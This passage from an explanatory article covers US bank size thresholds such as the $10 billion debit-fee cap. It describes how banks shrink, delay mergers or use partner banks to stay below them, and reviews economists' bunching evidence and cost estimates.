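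The bank could also keep its customers but move their deposits to other banks through a deposit network, or offer them a money-market fund, which invests in short-term debt. The transfer has to go one way, because the bank's total doesn't change if the network sends back an equal amount from other banks' customers. The bank would earn $800,000 a year instead of $4 million if it received a 0.2% fee on the money it places elsewhere.

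Shrinking only at year-end is far cheaper. Moving the $400 million out for one week costs about $77,000 in lost profit and protects up to $10.5 million a year in card fees. A bank that does this every December also never files four reports in a row above $10 billion, so it stays out of consumer supervision. As the card-fee rule is worded, a bank could dip below $10 billion only every second December and face the cap for just six months in every 24, because each time it goes back above the line, the cap doesn't apply until July.

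An average is harder to get around. If the bank reports $10.3 billion in three quarters, it has to report $9.1 billion in the fourth to keep its average at $10 billion. It would have to shed $1.2 billion, three times as much. But the average uses only four days a year, so a bank willing to shrink briefly before each of them could be larger the rest of the time. Counting daily balances would prevent this but would require more reporting.

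Finally, a bank can postpone a purchase. Suppose a bank with $7 billion in assets has agreed to buy one with $4 billion. If the deal closes on 20 December, the cap starts the following July. If it closes on 4 January, the cap starts a year later, and the extra year is worth $10.5 million if the combined bank has 50 million card purchases. The buyer gives up about two weeks of the other bank's profit, or $1.6 million if that bank earns 1% on its assets. A longer delay costs more and gives the seller time to find another buyer.

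### How the rules block cruder methods

Splitting a $12 billion bank into two $6 billion banks with the same owner would avoid consumer supervision, which depends on the assets in each bank's own report. It would not avoid the card-fee cap, because each bank has to add the other's assets to its own, or the enhanced standards on large holding companies, which depend on the consolidated total. The two banks would also need separate boards, accounts and examinations, which may well cost more than the supervision they avoid.

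When two banks below $10 billion merge, the agencies decide when consumer supervision begins by adding together the assets the banks reported in past quarters, as if they had already been one bank. If the total was above $10 billion in each of the previous four quarters, supervision begins in the first full quarter after the merger, rather than a year later.

Regulators can also use two measures at once. Hou and Warusawitharana cite a capital rule for banks that trade securities, which applies if trading positions reach either $1 billion or 10% of total assets. A bank would have to stay under both to avoid the rule. The percentage threshold was redundant at the end of 2017, since none of the 30 firms covered had reached it without also exceeding $1 billion.

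Staying below the line for the large-bank standards does not guarantee a bank lighter treatment. The Fed's rules, in LegalFix's *§ 252.3*, preserve whatever power it has under other laws to impose extra capital requirements, stress tests or other standards on "any company". Unlike a threshold, which applies automatically, this power requires the Fed to decide to act against a particular company.

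The card-fee rule includes no comparable reserve power over small banks. The Federal Reserve's *Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing* (2011) prohibits circumvention and evasion, but the exemption in BankersOnline's *Sec. 235.5* frees small banks from that prohibition as well as from the cap. This holds even for a bank that gets below the line by shrinking for a week each December. The prohibition is therefore aimed mainly at banks above the line that try to recover the lost fees by another route.

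### Cards from partner banks

Only companies under common ownership or control have their assets counted together. A financial technology firm, or fintech, can offer a debit card through an app while an unrelated bank with less than $10 billion in assets holds the customers' money. That bank counts as the card's issuer and can collect the uncapped fee, however large the fintech is. The bank shares the fee with the fintech under their contract.

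The Fed's commentary describes an arrangement of this kind for prepaid cards. One company distributes the cards and may track each customer's balance, while the bank holds all the money in a pooled account. The bank is the issuer because it authorises customers to spend from that account.

Based on the earlier figures, a fintech whose customers make 100 million $40 purchases a year would have an extra $21 million to share with its partner. This assumes the card network pays exempt banks more, which the law allows but does not require. According to the Federal Reserve's *Compliance Guide to Small Entities*, the Fed publishes each network's average fees for exempt and non-exempt banks so that small banks can compare them.

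A fintech's deposits count towards its partner bank's assets, so a successful fintech could push its partner over $10 billion. The fintech can prevent this by spreading its customers' money among several banks. A fintech with $15 billion in deposits could place $3 billion with each of five partners. The card-fee rule combines the assets of banks with the same owner, so a bank would gain nothing by splitting itself up this way, but the partner banks have different owners and are counted separately.

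Zywicki describes these partnerships as largely a way to avoid the $10 billion line. That probably overstates the motive, because a fintech without a banking licence needs a partner to hold insured deposits regardless of the card-fee rules. The fee cap does give it a strong reason to choose a small partner over a large one. Some community banks are earning more from the partnerships, which fits the exemption's purpose if Congress wanted to protect their income, but not if it wanted to spare merchants high fees on cards with a very large customer base.

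Under the Fed's rules, a small company gets no exemption for a card that draws on accounts its customers already have at large banks, because the issuer must hold the account itself. However, some reloadable prepaid cards are exempt whatever the size of the bank, if they meet conditions on marketing and fees.

### The temporary relief of 2020

During the pandemic, the government encouraged banks to make loans that pushed many of them over the asset thresholds. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, banks lent to small businesses to keep workers on the payroll. The government guaranteed the loans and could later forgive them. Lenders with less than $10 billion in assets made 2.7 million of these loans, worth about $234 billion. Some community banks grew by more than 25% in the first half of 2020.

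*Temporary Asset Thresholds* (2020), by the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, estimated that about 44 holding companies and 582 community banks had crossed a threshold by the end of June. The estimate covers every threshold of $10 billion or less, including some in the hundreds of millions, so it does not show how many banks were about to lose card income.

The three agencies let banks with under $10 billion in assets at the end of 2019 use that year's figure until the end of 2021. In their example, a card issuer had $9.9 billion at the end of 2019 and $10.1 billion at the end of each of the next two years. The cap would normally have applied to it from July 2021, but the relief delayed this to July 2022.

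One of the agencies' reasons was that banks approaching a threshold might become reluctant to keep lending. Critics of thresholds had made this point for years, and regulators were conceding it, at least for an emergency.

The relief was broader than its justification because it ignored all growth in 2020 and 2021. A bank that had expanded its ordinary property lending benefited as much as one that held many pandemic loans. Subtracting only the pandemic loans would have matched the relief to the problem more closely. Instead, the agencies kept the power to refuse relief to individual banks. *Relief for Community Banking Organizations Experiencing Unexpected Asset Growth* (Gibbs, 2021) gives growth through a merger as a possible ground for refusal, but adds that the Fed expected to use the power only in exceptional cases.

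The agencies did not list consumer supervision among the thresholds. Under the ordinary rule, a bank that reported more than $10 billion in assets from June 2020 to March 2021 would have come under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's supervision in April 2021, while the relief still protected its card fees.

### Zions drops its holding company

Zions Bancorporation, a Utah company with $66 billion in assets, left the large-bank regime in 2018 without shrinking. The enhanced standards applied to bank holding companies, so Zions arranged to stop being one. It had merged its seven banks into one in late 2015, according to SL Enterprise's *Zions announces restructuring, will petition to lose 'too big to fail' status*. By the end of 2017 that bank held 99.7% of the group's assets. In April 2018 the holding company agreed to merge into the bank.

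The "Hotel California" clause covered companies that had at least $50 billion in assets on 1 January 2010 and had taken rescue capital in the crisis. Zions had $51 billion in assets on that date and had received $1.4 billion in rescue capital, which it repaid in 2012. The Fed decided that the surviving bank would be the company's successor and so would remain under the enhanced standards. But the clause let a company appeal to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which could release it by a two-thirds vote that included the council's chair.

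The clause applied to a company that "ceases" to be a bank holding company, and the surviving bank had never been one. In the *Final Decision of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2018), the council first held that the clause covered the bank anyway, since otherwise any company could escape it by merging into a bank.

It then granted the appeal because it found no significant risk that trouble at Zions would threaten the financial system. Zions ranked last among the 40 institutions that reported data on indicators like those in the Basel score. The written decision runs to more than 40 pages, although an automatic threshold was supposed to spare officials from judging banks individually.

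Dropping a holding company has drawbacks. The law firm Davis Polk points out in *Zions to Shed Its Holding Company* that few standalone banks have publicly traded shares, so it may be harder for them to raise capital. A bank without a holding company also faces tighter limits on underwriting securities and selling insurance. These limits mattered little to Zions, which mostly took deposits and made loans, but they would hurt a bank with a large securities business.

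The 2018 Act became law in May, before the council decided the Zions case, and immediately raised the threshold to $100 billion. Zions would then have been free of most of the enhanced standards even with a holding company. Davis Polk thought this had almost certainly influenced the council, so the case is weak evidence of how the council would have treated a bank that was still above the threshold.

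Banks that had taken no rescue money, or had less than $50 billion in assets on 1 January 2010, did not need the council's permission. First Republic had $87.8 billion in assets at the end of 2017 but no holding company, so the enhanced standards for bank holding companies did not apply to it, even when the threshold was $50 billion.

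## Testing whether banks cluster just below a threshold

A bank that reports $9.9 billion in assets may be avoiding the $10 billion threshold, or it may happen to be that size. Economists therefore look across many banks for bunching, an unusual cluster just below the threshold. They can't observe the sizes banks would have chosen without the rules, so they usually compare the cluster with bank sizes before the law or around dollar amounts that trigger no new requirements.

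### How the test works

The researcher first chooses a window of asset sizes around the threshold. A bank with $5 billion in assets isn't deciding whether to cross $10 billion, so including it adds little information. But a very narrow window contains hardly any banks, and it may not extend to the size the marginal bank would have reached, which was $10.3 billion in one earlier example and $11.35 billion in another. A window from $9 billion to $11 billion is a reasonable compromise.

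Few banks are close to a threshold at any one time, so researchers usually pool several years of data and count each bank once per quarterly report. A bank that stays at $9.8 billion in assets for three years counts as 12 "bank-quarters".

The researcher then calculates the cumulative distribution, which is the share of bank-quarters at or below each size in the window. The table shows an invented example with 20 bank-quarters before a law and 20 after it.

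| Assets up to | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| $9.5 billion | 5 (25%) | 5 (25%) |
| $10 billion | 10 (50%) | 14 (70%) |
| $10.5 billion | 15 (75%) | 15 (75%) |
| $11 billion | 20 (100%) | 20 (100%) |

Before the Dodd-Frank Act, sizes are evenly spread, so the share of observations at or below each size rises in a straight line on a graph. After the Act, four of the five observations that would have been between $10 billion and $10.5 billion are just under $10 billion instead. The new line therefore climbs steeply just below the threshold and is almost flat just above it. The two lines meet again at $10.5 billion because banks that would have been larger than that cross the threshold anyway.

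Shares always add up to 100%, so they can't show whether the number of banks in the window has risen or fallen. The researcher also has to count the banks on each side of the threshold.

### The cluster at $10 billion

Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang of the New York Fed ran this test for their 2016 post on Liberty Street Economics, comparing roughly five years on either side of the Act. Among bank-quarters with assets between $9 billion and $11 billion, the share under $10 billion rose from 48% before the Act to 77% after it. They found no such shift among banks with $7 billion to $9 billion in assets, or among those with $11 billion to $13 billion.

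A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks whether chance could explain the change. It measures the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative lines and calculates how often a gap that large would appear if both sets of sizes came from the same distribution. The gap was at least 29 percentage points, large enough to reject chance with 99% confidence.

That confidence may be too high. The standard version of the test treats every observation as independent, but a bank's assets in June closely predict its assets in September. Old National, an Indiana bank, hovered around the threshold for several quarters, according to Banking Exchange, and would have counted as a new observation each time. A gap of about 13 points would be enough for 99% confidence with 300 independent observations in each period, but with 30 the gap would have to be about 42 points. The effective number of independent observations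 is probably somewhere between 30 and 300, since only about ten banks at a time had assets between $9 billion and $10 billion. A researcher can allow for the dependence between quarters by resampling whole banks instead of single quarters.

Morgan and Yang also followed banks over time. For each quarter, they took the banks with between $9 billion and $10 billion in assets and checked whether each was above $10 billion in all of the next four quarters. Before the Act, this happened in 25 of 167 bank-quarters, or 15%. Afterwards it happened in 16 of 217, or 7%. The rate fell because there were both fewer crossings and more bank-quarters just below the threshold.

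The trade publication MReport reported the opposite, telling its readers that banks were not avoiding the threshold. It presented the post's opening remark, that there were plenty of anecdotes about banks avoiding the threshold but "no systematic evidence", as the economists' finding. The remark described what was known before the post, and the economists promised some evidence in the next sentence. MReport's own next paragraph included the rise from 48% to 77%.

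Two years later, Hou and Warusawitharana counted holding companies within 20% of each threshold in a three-year period before the crisis and another after the Act. The table shows the average number per quarter.

| Threshold | Years | Just below | Just above | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2003–2006 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| $10 billion | 2015–2017 | 22.6 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| $50 billion | 2003–2006 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
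| $50 billion | 2015–2017 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

The ratio of 3.3 is the average of the quarterly ratios, which gives more influence to quarters when very few banks were above the threshold. It is therefore higher than 22.6 divided by 8.1, which is 2.8.

The number of companies just below the $10 billion threshold more than doubled, while the number just above it hardly changed. If the 30.7 companies in the later window had split in the same proportions as before the crisis, about 17 would have been below the threshold and 14 above. By this rough estimate, about six of the companies below $10 billion would otherwise have been above it.

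Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, found a similar cluster below $10 billion and used it to estimate the cost of regulation. The ratio of banks with $10 billion to $11 billion in assets to those with $9 billion to $10 billion fell from 1.09 before the crisis to 0.42 from mid-2010 to mid-2018. The share of banks in this combined range that were below the threshold therefore rose from 48% to 70%. The three teams studied many of the same banks over overlapping years, so their agreement mostly shows that the result doesn't depend on one choice of asset range or dates.

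### Round numbers that carry no duty

Banks might cluster below $10 billion simply because managers like round numbers. A chief executive could announce a target of $10 billion and then pause before setting another. If managers behave this way, banks should cluster below other round numbers too.

Banks don't seem to cluster just below asset sizes where no major duty begins. Hou and Warusawitharana repeated their count at $25 billion, one such size, and the ratio was 1.4 both before and after the crisis. Alvero and colleagues found no cluster at $20 billion or $40 billion, and none at $10 billion or $50 billion before the Act. Economists call such checks placebo tests, after the dummy pills in drug trials.

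A placebo test at another size would miss one alternative explanation. If a group of banks happened to be growing at about the same pace and had reached $9 billion by 2015, there would be an unusual number of banks below $10 billion and few above for a few years, even if none were avoiding the threshold. The timing is evidence against this, because such a group should have grown past $10 billion. When Alvero and colleagues plotted bank sizes year by year, the cluster appeared immediately after the Act, and leaving out the first three years made little difference to their estimates.

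A regulator also can't tell from these tests which duty the banks were avoiding, because the card-fee cap, consumer examinations and the company-run stress test were all introduced at the $10 billion threshold within a few years of each other. Researchers could separate them by comparing banks with different amounts of card business, or by looking for banks that shrink only around 31 December, the date on which assets are measured for the cap.

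### Why $50 billion is harder to judge

Larger banks are less common than smaller ones, so there are normally more banks just below a threshold than just above it. If 100 banks have more than $10 billion in assets, and the number above any given size halves whenever that size doubles, then 125 banks have more than $8 billion and about 83 have more than $12 billion. That puts 25 banks in the $2 billion below the threshold and 17 in the $2 billion above it, a ratio of 1.5 even if no bank is avoiding the threshold.

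Alvero and colleagues found that bank sizes before the Act roughly followed such a pattern, called a power law. In a power law, the ratio is the same at every size if the window is the same percentage on either side. A ratio of 1.5 would be unremarkable at $50 billion too, so the 1.6 that Hou and Warusawitharana found there before the crisis needs no special explanation. Their later figure of 2.4 is higher than thinning alone would suggest, but it is based on few companies, an average of 3.4 below the line and 1.8 above.

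The calculation that gives about six extra companies below $10 billion gives about a third of one company below $50 billion. If one company had moved from just below $50 billion to just above it, the averages would have been 2.4 below and 2.8 above, eliminating the apparent cluster. The same move at $10 billion would have left averages of 21.6 below and 9.1 above. The number of companies also fell on both sides of $50 billion. Avoidance alone wouldn't explain this, because companies that held back from crossing should still appear just below the line.

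Morgan and Yang also looked at $50 billion but concluded that there were too few holding companies near that threshold to tell whether they clustered below it. Alvero and colleagues did find a bulge in a narrower window, between $48 billion and $52 billion. That window probably contained even fewer companies in any one quarter, so much of the bulge could come from a handful of them reporting similar assets quarter after quarter.

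Better evidence comes from comparing bank sizes before and after the $50 billion threshold was removed. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) reports that about 75% of observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below the threshold while it was in force, and a smaller share afterwards. Larger banks were rarer than smaller ones in both periods, so that alone can't easily explain the change. The comparison is imperfect because the later years include the pandemic, when a surge in deposits made many banks larger.

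Looking at a single period would have been misleading, because almost three-quarters of the observations around $250 billion were already below that figure before the 2019 tailoring rule made it one of the main thresholds. The Cleveland Fed suggests this may be because there are fewer banks at larger sizes. Avoidance could also have contributed, since some stricter capital and liquidity rules already started at $250 billion. The Cleveland Fed didn't attempt the test around $700 billion, where only six banks had between $600 billion and $800 billion in assets from 2020 to 2023.

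### The study that found no avoidance

Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech (2018), in *Competition and complementarities in retail banking*, concluded that banks subject to the card-fee cap had not strategically avoided the $10 billion threshold. Their main aim was to measure how the cap affected banks' income by comparing banks above the threshold with banks below it. They checked for avoidance because the comparison would be unreliable if banks had chosen their side of the threshold because of the cap.

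A March 2014 draft of *Bank Profitability and Debit Card Interchange Regulation* counted how many banks with between $5 billion and $10 billion in assets at the end of one year had reached $10 billion by the end of the next. Three of 36 did so in 2009, two of 35 in 2010, two of 38 in 2011 and two of 37 in 2012. The draft treated 2011 as the first year in which banks could have responded, because the Fed did not decide until mid-2011 which date's assets would count. The share of banks reaching $10 billion was therefore 7% across 2009 and 2010, before they could have responded, and 5% across 2011 and 2012.

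These numbers are too small to rule out avoidance. At the earlier rate, about five of the 75 later cases would have ended in a crossing. If the rate had halved, as it did in Morgan and Yang's data, two or three would have. The actual number was four, and a difference of one or two banks could easily be chance.

The window also included many banks too far below $10 billion to face a decision about crossing it. If the number of banks falls with size as in the example above, about one in nine banks between $5 billion and $10 billion has more than $9 billion, or about four of the 37 banks in 2012. Even if all four had deliberately stopped growing, the other 33 would have hidden most of the effect.

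Kay and colleagues recognised that few banks crossed the threshold, and also compared growth rates. In 2011, banks with between $5 billion and $10 billion in assets grew by about 2.3%, the same as banks in general. In 2012 they grew by 1.6%, against 4.1% for all banks. The slower growth is consistent with avoidance, but the standard error on the 1.6% was also 1.6 percentage points, so the group's true growth rate could plausibly have been anywhere from slightly negative to almost 5%. The researchers also found no sign that banks between $10 billion and $15 billion were shrinking to get back under $10 billion. They suggested repeating the analysis after more banks had grown close to the threshold.

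The wide window and the small number of crossings explain the disagreement more convincingly than the early end date of Hou and Warusawitharana's data, which cover 2015 to 2017. If the cluster appeared as quickly as Alvero and colleagues found, it should already have been there in 2012. Year-end figures were a sensible choice for studying the cap, but they gave fewer observations than quarterly data would have.

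Researchers may also disagree partly because they asked different questions. Kay and colleagues wanted to know whether banks were avoiding the cap, whereas a cluster below $10 billion could come from any of the duties that start there. The cap might matter less than banks feared, because Kay and colleagues estimate in the published article that affected banks recovered more than 90% of their lost card income by charging customers more for their accounts. The bank in the earlier examples, which loses $10.5 million a year to the cap, would then be only about $1 million a year worse off.

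The 90% figure is uncertain, because the 2014 draft put the recovery at about 30%, which would leave the same bank about $7 million worse off. A bank also has to decide whether to cross the threshold before it knows how many customers will accept higher fees, which is harder to predict if exempt banks nearby still offer free accounts. It could therefore stay below the threshold to avoid a loss that would have been much smaller than it expected.

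### Staying below or waiting to cross

A cluster can form even if every bank in it intends to cross the threshold. If five banks reach $9 billion each year and each takes a year to grow to $10 billion, about five banks will be in that range at any time. If each bank instead delays crossing and spends two years in the range, there will be about ten, although five will still cross each year.

Morgan and Yang acknowledged that the pattern they found might last only until banks could cross the threshold with a big merger. Their figures are about as consistent with banks delaying a crossing as with banks staying below for good. If banks could leave the $9 billion to $10 billion range only by crossing, 25 crossings in 167 bank-quarters before the Act would imply an average stay of about seven quarters, and 16 in 217 afterward would imply about 14. These estimates are rough because some banks leave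 by shrinking or being bought, but plenty of banks were still crossing after the Act.

Vincent Hui, a consultant to banks, told MReport that banks were mostly delaying while they worked out what crossing the threshold would cost and how to replace the income they would lose. First Midwest, which had $9.1 billion in assets in September 2014, seems to have been one of them. Its chief executive told SNL, a financial data firm, that he didn't expect the bank to cross in 2015 unless it made a larger acquisition, according to Banking Exchange.

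Customers may go without loans while a bank delays crossing the threshold. But a bank that waits two years and then crosses holds back much less lending than one that stays at $9.9 billion permanently. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to follow individual banks for years, including those that merge.

Mergers can also distort the count of banks just above the threshold. A bank that grows from below $10 billion in assets to more than $12 billion in one merger is missing from the count of banks between $10 billion and $12 billion, even though it has crossed the threshold. Old National expected crossing to reduce its card income by $2 million to $3 million a quarter, and it cut its investments and sold loans to avoid going slightly over. Its chief executive, Robert Jones, called being slightly over "half-pregnant", Banking Exchange reported. He wanted the bank to reach $12 billion to $12.5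 billion to make up for the lost income.

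## Estimating the cost of regulation from the clustering

If banks give up business to stay under $10 billion in assets, the profit they forgo suggests how much they expect the rules to cost them. Economists call this approach revealed preference because it relies on what firms do instead of what they say. Alvero and colleagues used it to estimate the cost of regulation in a study published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2023. In their 2022 working paper, they put the cost of crossing $10 billion at about 0.41% of a bank's annual profit, far below most of the figures that banks and their allies have given. The estimate depends heavily on how much profit a bank loses when it shrinks a little.

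### What a bank loses by shrinking

In the model, a bank collects deposits and lends the money out. To attract more deposits, it has to offer a higher interest rate, which it pays on all its deposits. Its margin (profit per dollar of assets) therefore falls as it grows.

Suppose each 1% of growth lowers the bank's margin by 1% of a fixed amount k. Let A be the size the bank would choose if there were no threshold, and m its margin at that size. Growing by another 1% would add 1% of mA to its profit through extra lending, but subtract 1% of kA by lowering the margin on its existing assets. The bank stops growing when the gain equals the loss, so m = k at size A.

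Now let T be the threshold and d the natural logarithm of A divided by T. For small gaps, d is close to the percentage difference, so a bank that would prefer $11 billion has a d of about 0.095 at the $10 billion line. Shrinking from A to T raises the bank's margin by kd, which is the same as md. The bank can therefore

- stay at the threshold and earn m(1 + d)T, or
- grow to A and earn mA, minus the fraction t of that profit that regulation costs it.

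The marginal bank is the one that earns the same either way:

mA(1 − t) = m(1 + d)T

The margin m is on both sides and cancels out. Since d is the logarithm of A/T, T/A equals e^(−d), and the equation becomes

t = 1 − (1 + d)e^(−d).

When d is small, e^(−d) is roughly 1 − d + d²/2. Multiplying that by 1 + d gives 1 − d²/2 plus a d³ term small enough to ignore, so t is about d²/2. The table compares this approximation with the exact formula at the $10 billion threshold.

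| Preferred size of the marginal bank | d | Cost as a share of profit | Shortcut, d²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.5 billion | 0.049 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| $11 billion | 0.095 | 0.43% | 0.45% |
| $12 billion | 0.182 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| $17 billion | 0.531 | 10% | 14% |

A bank that would prefer to have $11 billion in assets, and would earn the data's average of 1.6% on them, would make $176 million a year. If it shrinks to $10 billion, its margin rises to about 1.75% and it makes $175.25 million, which is $750,000, or 0.43%, less. If the bank is indifferent between shrinking and crossing the threshold, the rules must cost it $750,000 a year.

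### From the cluster to a number

Researchers can't see which bank is the marginal one, so they infer its size from the cluster. Suppose ten banks would have been spread evenly between $10 billion and $11 billion in assets without the rules. If all ten are at the threshold instead, the marginal bank would have had $11 billion. If only the five smallest are, it would have had $10.5 billion.

The counts by Hou and Warusawitharana in the previous section allow a rough check. About 14 companies should have had between $10 billion and $12 billion in assets after the Act, but about six of them were missing. If the 14 had been spread evenly over that range, the missing six would have filled the first $0.9 billion above the $10 billion line, so the marginal bank would have had about $10.9 billion in assets.

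Alvero and colleagues did this more carefully, assuming that bank sizes would follow a power law without the rules and that every bank between the threshold and the marginal bank moves to the threshold. Real banks don't land exactly on $10 billion, because customers move their deposits and asset prices change, so the researchers added a random error to each bank's size. They then used maximum likelihood to find the marginal bank, the spread of errors and the steepness of the power law that make the actual bank sizes most likely.

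The cost estimates use quarterly reports from mid-2010 to mid-2018. The sample for the lower threshold covers banks with $3 billion to $40 billion in assets, and the sample for the upper one covers all banks above $40 billion. Placebo tests repeat the analysis for the years before the Act and at round numbers where no major duty begins. The standard errors measure how much each cost estimate could vary by chance.

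| Size tested | Years | Marginal bank | Cost as a share of profit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2010–2018 | $10.97 billion | 0.41% | 0.07 points |
| $50 billion | 2010–2018 | $52.39 billion | 0.11% | 0.05 points |
| $10 billion (placebo) | 2001–2007 | $10.00 billion | 0.005% | 0.003 points |
| $50 billion (placebo) | 2001–2007 | $51.22 billion | 0.03% | 0.03 points |
| $20 billion (placebo) | 2010–2017 | $20.02 billion | 0.004% | 0.003 points |
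| $40 billion (placebo) | 2010–2017 | $40.51 billion | 0.01% | 0.07 points |

The estimate at $10 billion is convincing evidence that the rules had some cost. It is about 80 times the placebo estimate for the same threshold before the Act, and assuming a log-normal distribution of bank sizes instead lowers it only to 0.34%.

The $50 billion result is much weaker. The estimate is only 0.08 points higher than the placebo figure from before the Act, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.06 points. The test at $40 billion was so imprecise that it could have missed a cost as large as the one found at $50 billion. The true uncertainty is probably greater at both thresholds, because the standard errors treat quarterly reports from the same bank as independent.

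A bank with $50 billion in assets that earns 1.6% on them makes $800 million a year. The two costs total 0.52% of that profit, or $4.16 million, which Alvero and colleagues compare to the pay of 52 compliance officers. About $3.3 million of this is for the duties that begin at $10 billion, assuming their cost grows in proportion to profit. But the researchers measured that cost only among banks near $10 billion. If it were fixed, it would still be about $0.66 million at $50 billion, and the total would be about $1.5 million.

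That leaves less than $900,000 a year for all the requirements that used to begin at $50 billion, including the Fed's stress test, the living will and the liquidity rules. It seems unlikely that a bank could meet them all for what 11 compliance officers cost, unless it was already doing most of what they required.

### Asking the banks

Most other estimates are higher. Alvero and colleagues converted several of them into shares of profit: 9.9% from a survey of ten banks by *Bank Director* magazine, 0.9% from JPMorgan and Citigroup figures, and 1.1% from the Minneapolis Fed's estimate of what banks would spend on new staff.

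Ten banks are too few to represent the industry, and even banks that don't want to exaggerate would struggle to say how much the Act cost them. In *How Much Did Dodd-Frank Cost?*, Hinkes-Jones quotes the consultant Karen Petrou, who considers the calculation almost impossible because banks don't record Dodd-Frank spending separately. For example, they started running stress tests in 2009, before the Act required them.

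Another of the converted figures, 1.8% of profit, comes from government estimates, though it is sometimes described as a survey result. The American Action Forum, a centre-right research group, added up the costs that agencies had published for their own rules. The total had reached $36 billion and 73 million hours of paperwork by the Act's sixth anniversary, according to Mondaq's *AAF Researchers Say Dodd-Frank's Sixth Year Is Its Most Expensive Yet*. Agencies make these forecasts before they know how firms will respond, and the forecasts are often incomplete. The group complained in *Dodd-Frank Fails at Measuring Costs and Benefits* that agencies had put no price on 35.8 million hours of work.

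These figures also cover more than the cost of crossing a threshold. The 0.41% leaves out rules that apply to banks of all sizes, such as most of the mortgage rules, because a bank can't avoid them by staying small. A bank could truthfully report that Dodd-Frank costs it 2% of its profit and still save only 0.4% by staying below $10 billion.

Some of the best-known numbers differ even more in scope. CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* puts compliance costs at 24% of community banks' profit in 2016, but that figure covers all banking regulation, and most of these banks were far below $10 billion in assets. Rice University's *Bank compliance costs jumped more than $50B a year after Dodd-Frank Act* (2019) gives a total for the whole industry. AIER, a free-market research institute, estimated $65 billion a year by comparing banks' expenses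 with their trend before the Act. That estimate includes anything else that raised expenses after 2010, such as new technology or lawsuits left over from the crisis.

### Looking for the cost in banks' accounts

A researcher could also check whether expenses rose at the banks that had to comply. Alvero and colleagues did this in two ways and found almost no increase.

First they used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The affected banks had between $10 billion and $40 billion in assets in mid-2010, and the comparison banks had between $3 billion and $10 billion. They followed nine measures from 2003 to 2018, including salaries, legal fees and data processing. None rose significantly more at the larger banks, and communications costs fell.

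This finding is weak evidence against the 0.41% estimate, because the comparison could easily have missed a cost that small. For a bank that earns 1.6% on its assets, 0.41% of profit is less than 0.007% of assets. The standard error for total administrative expenses was almost three times as large, at 0.018% of assets. The comparison would probably have detected the 9.9% of profit from the *Bank Director* survey, which is about 0.16% of assets, if banks had spent the money on administration.

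The second test, a regression discontinuity, checked for a sudden jump in expenses at the threshold. Among banks with $8.6 billion to $11.4 billion in assets, auditing costs were higher above the threshold by 0.021% of assets, while most other expenses showed no clear change. For a $10 billion bank, the difference in auditing costs would be $2.1 million a year, three times the cost that the clustering implies for all the duties together. But with nine independent measures, the chance of at least one such result by luck would be better than one in three.

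Both tests are likely to understate the cost. A bank's expenses don't include the card income it loses to the fee cap or the return it gives up by holding more capital. Banks that expect compliance to be expensive also have the strongest reason to stay below the threshold, so the banks above it may be the ones with the lowest compliance costs. A bank at $9.8 billion that plans to cross may already be hiring compliance staff, which narrows the gap in spending between the two sides.

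### How a small cost can produce a visible cluster

In the model, a bank that would prefer $10.05 billion in assets loses only about $2,000 a year by shrinking to $10 billion, and one that would prefer $10.2 billion loses about $32,000. Even a trivial regulatory cost is enough to keep these banks at $10 billion, so a cluster below a threshold doesn't show that the rules are a heavy burden.

The losses are so small because a bank at its most profitable size earns almost nothing on its last few loans. If those loans were clearly profitable, the bank would have made more. The earlier examples assumed instead that each extra $100 million earned $1 million a year until the bank ran out of customers. Under that assumption, a bank that shrinks from $10.97 billion to $10 billion would give up $9.7 million a year, not $0.7 million, and the cost estimated from the same cluster would be about 14 times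 as high.

The model's assumption is standard in economics and makes sense for a bank that has had time to reach its preferred size. It is less convincing for a bank still growing quickly, because its next billion dollars of lending may be nearly as profitable as the previous billion.

The formula also assumes that growth reduces a bank's margin at the same rate whatever its size. To check this, Alvero and colleagues compared average margins before the Act, which were 2.3% for banks around $10 billion and 2.1% for banks around $11 billion. They concluded that the formula was off by only 0.04% of profit. That figure appears to be about ten times too low, because they used the drop in margin between the two sizes instead of the drop per unit of d, and the two sizes are only about 0.1 apart in d. With that correction, the possible error is about 0.4% of profit, as large as the estimate itself.

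The correction would lower the estimated cost towards zero, whereas assuming that the last loans are profitable raises it. Comparing margins across banks is a poor way to tell how one bank's margin changes as it grows, so neither adjustment improves the estimate. Together they show that the clustering alone isn't enough to determine the cost.

The cluster is also hard to measure because only about 400 quarterly reports after the Act fall between $9 billion and $11 billion. Alvero (2022), in *Three Essays in Financial Economics*, compared two methods. The traditional one counts the extra banks in a narrow band around the threshold, and gave values of d between 0.01 and 0.03. A newer one, which Alvero developed with Xiao, measures the whole bulge in the cumulative distribution, and gave 0.10. Because the estimated cost depends on the square of d, these results imply a cost of between 0.005%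 and 0.47% of profit.

The higher figure is more believable. In simulations where bank sizes varied randomly by about 4%, as they seem to around $10 billion, the newer method recovered 98% of the true d. One version of the traditional method recovered only 16%, because most of the banks that had shrunk were outside its narrow band.

### Reasons the true cost may be higher

Some banks end up above the threshold even though they would rather be below it. They may have promised credit to customers, or their managers may not be paying attention to the threshold. This makes the cluster smaller and the estimated cost lower. Alvero's correction in effect divides the estimated cost by the share of banks that can adjust. If half of them can, the estimate rises from 0.41% to about 0.8%.

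Banks that do adjust may also aim below $10 billion to leave a safety margin. In the model they aim for exactly $10 billion, so random changes push half of them over the line, where they have to comply anyway. If the marginal bank prefers $10.97 billion but has to go down to $9.6 billion to feel safe, it gives up 0.8% of its profit, again about twice the estimate.

This may be why the model doesn't fully reproduce the cluster. The ratio of banks just above $10 billion to banks just below it fell from 1.09 to 0.42 in the real data, but only from 0.88 to 0.56 in the simulated data.

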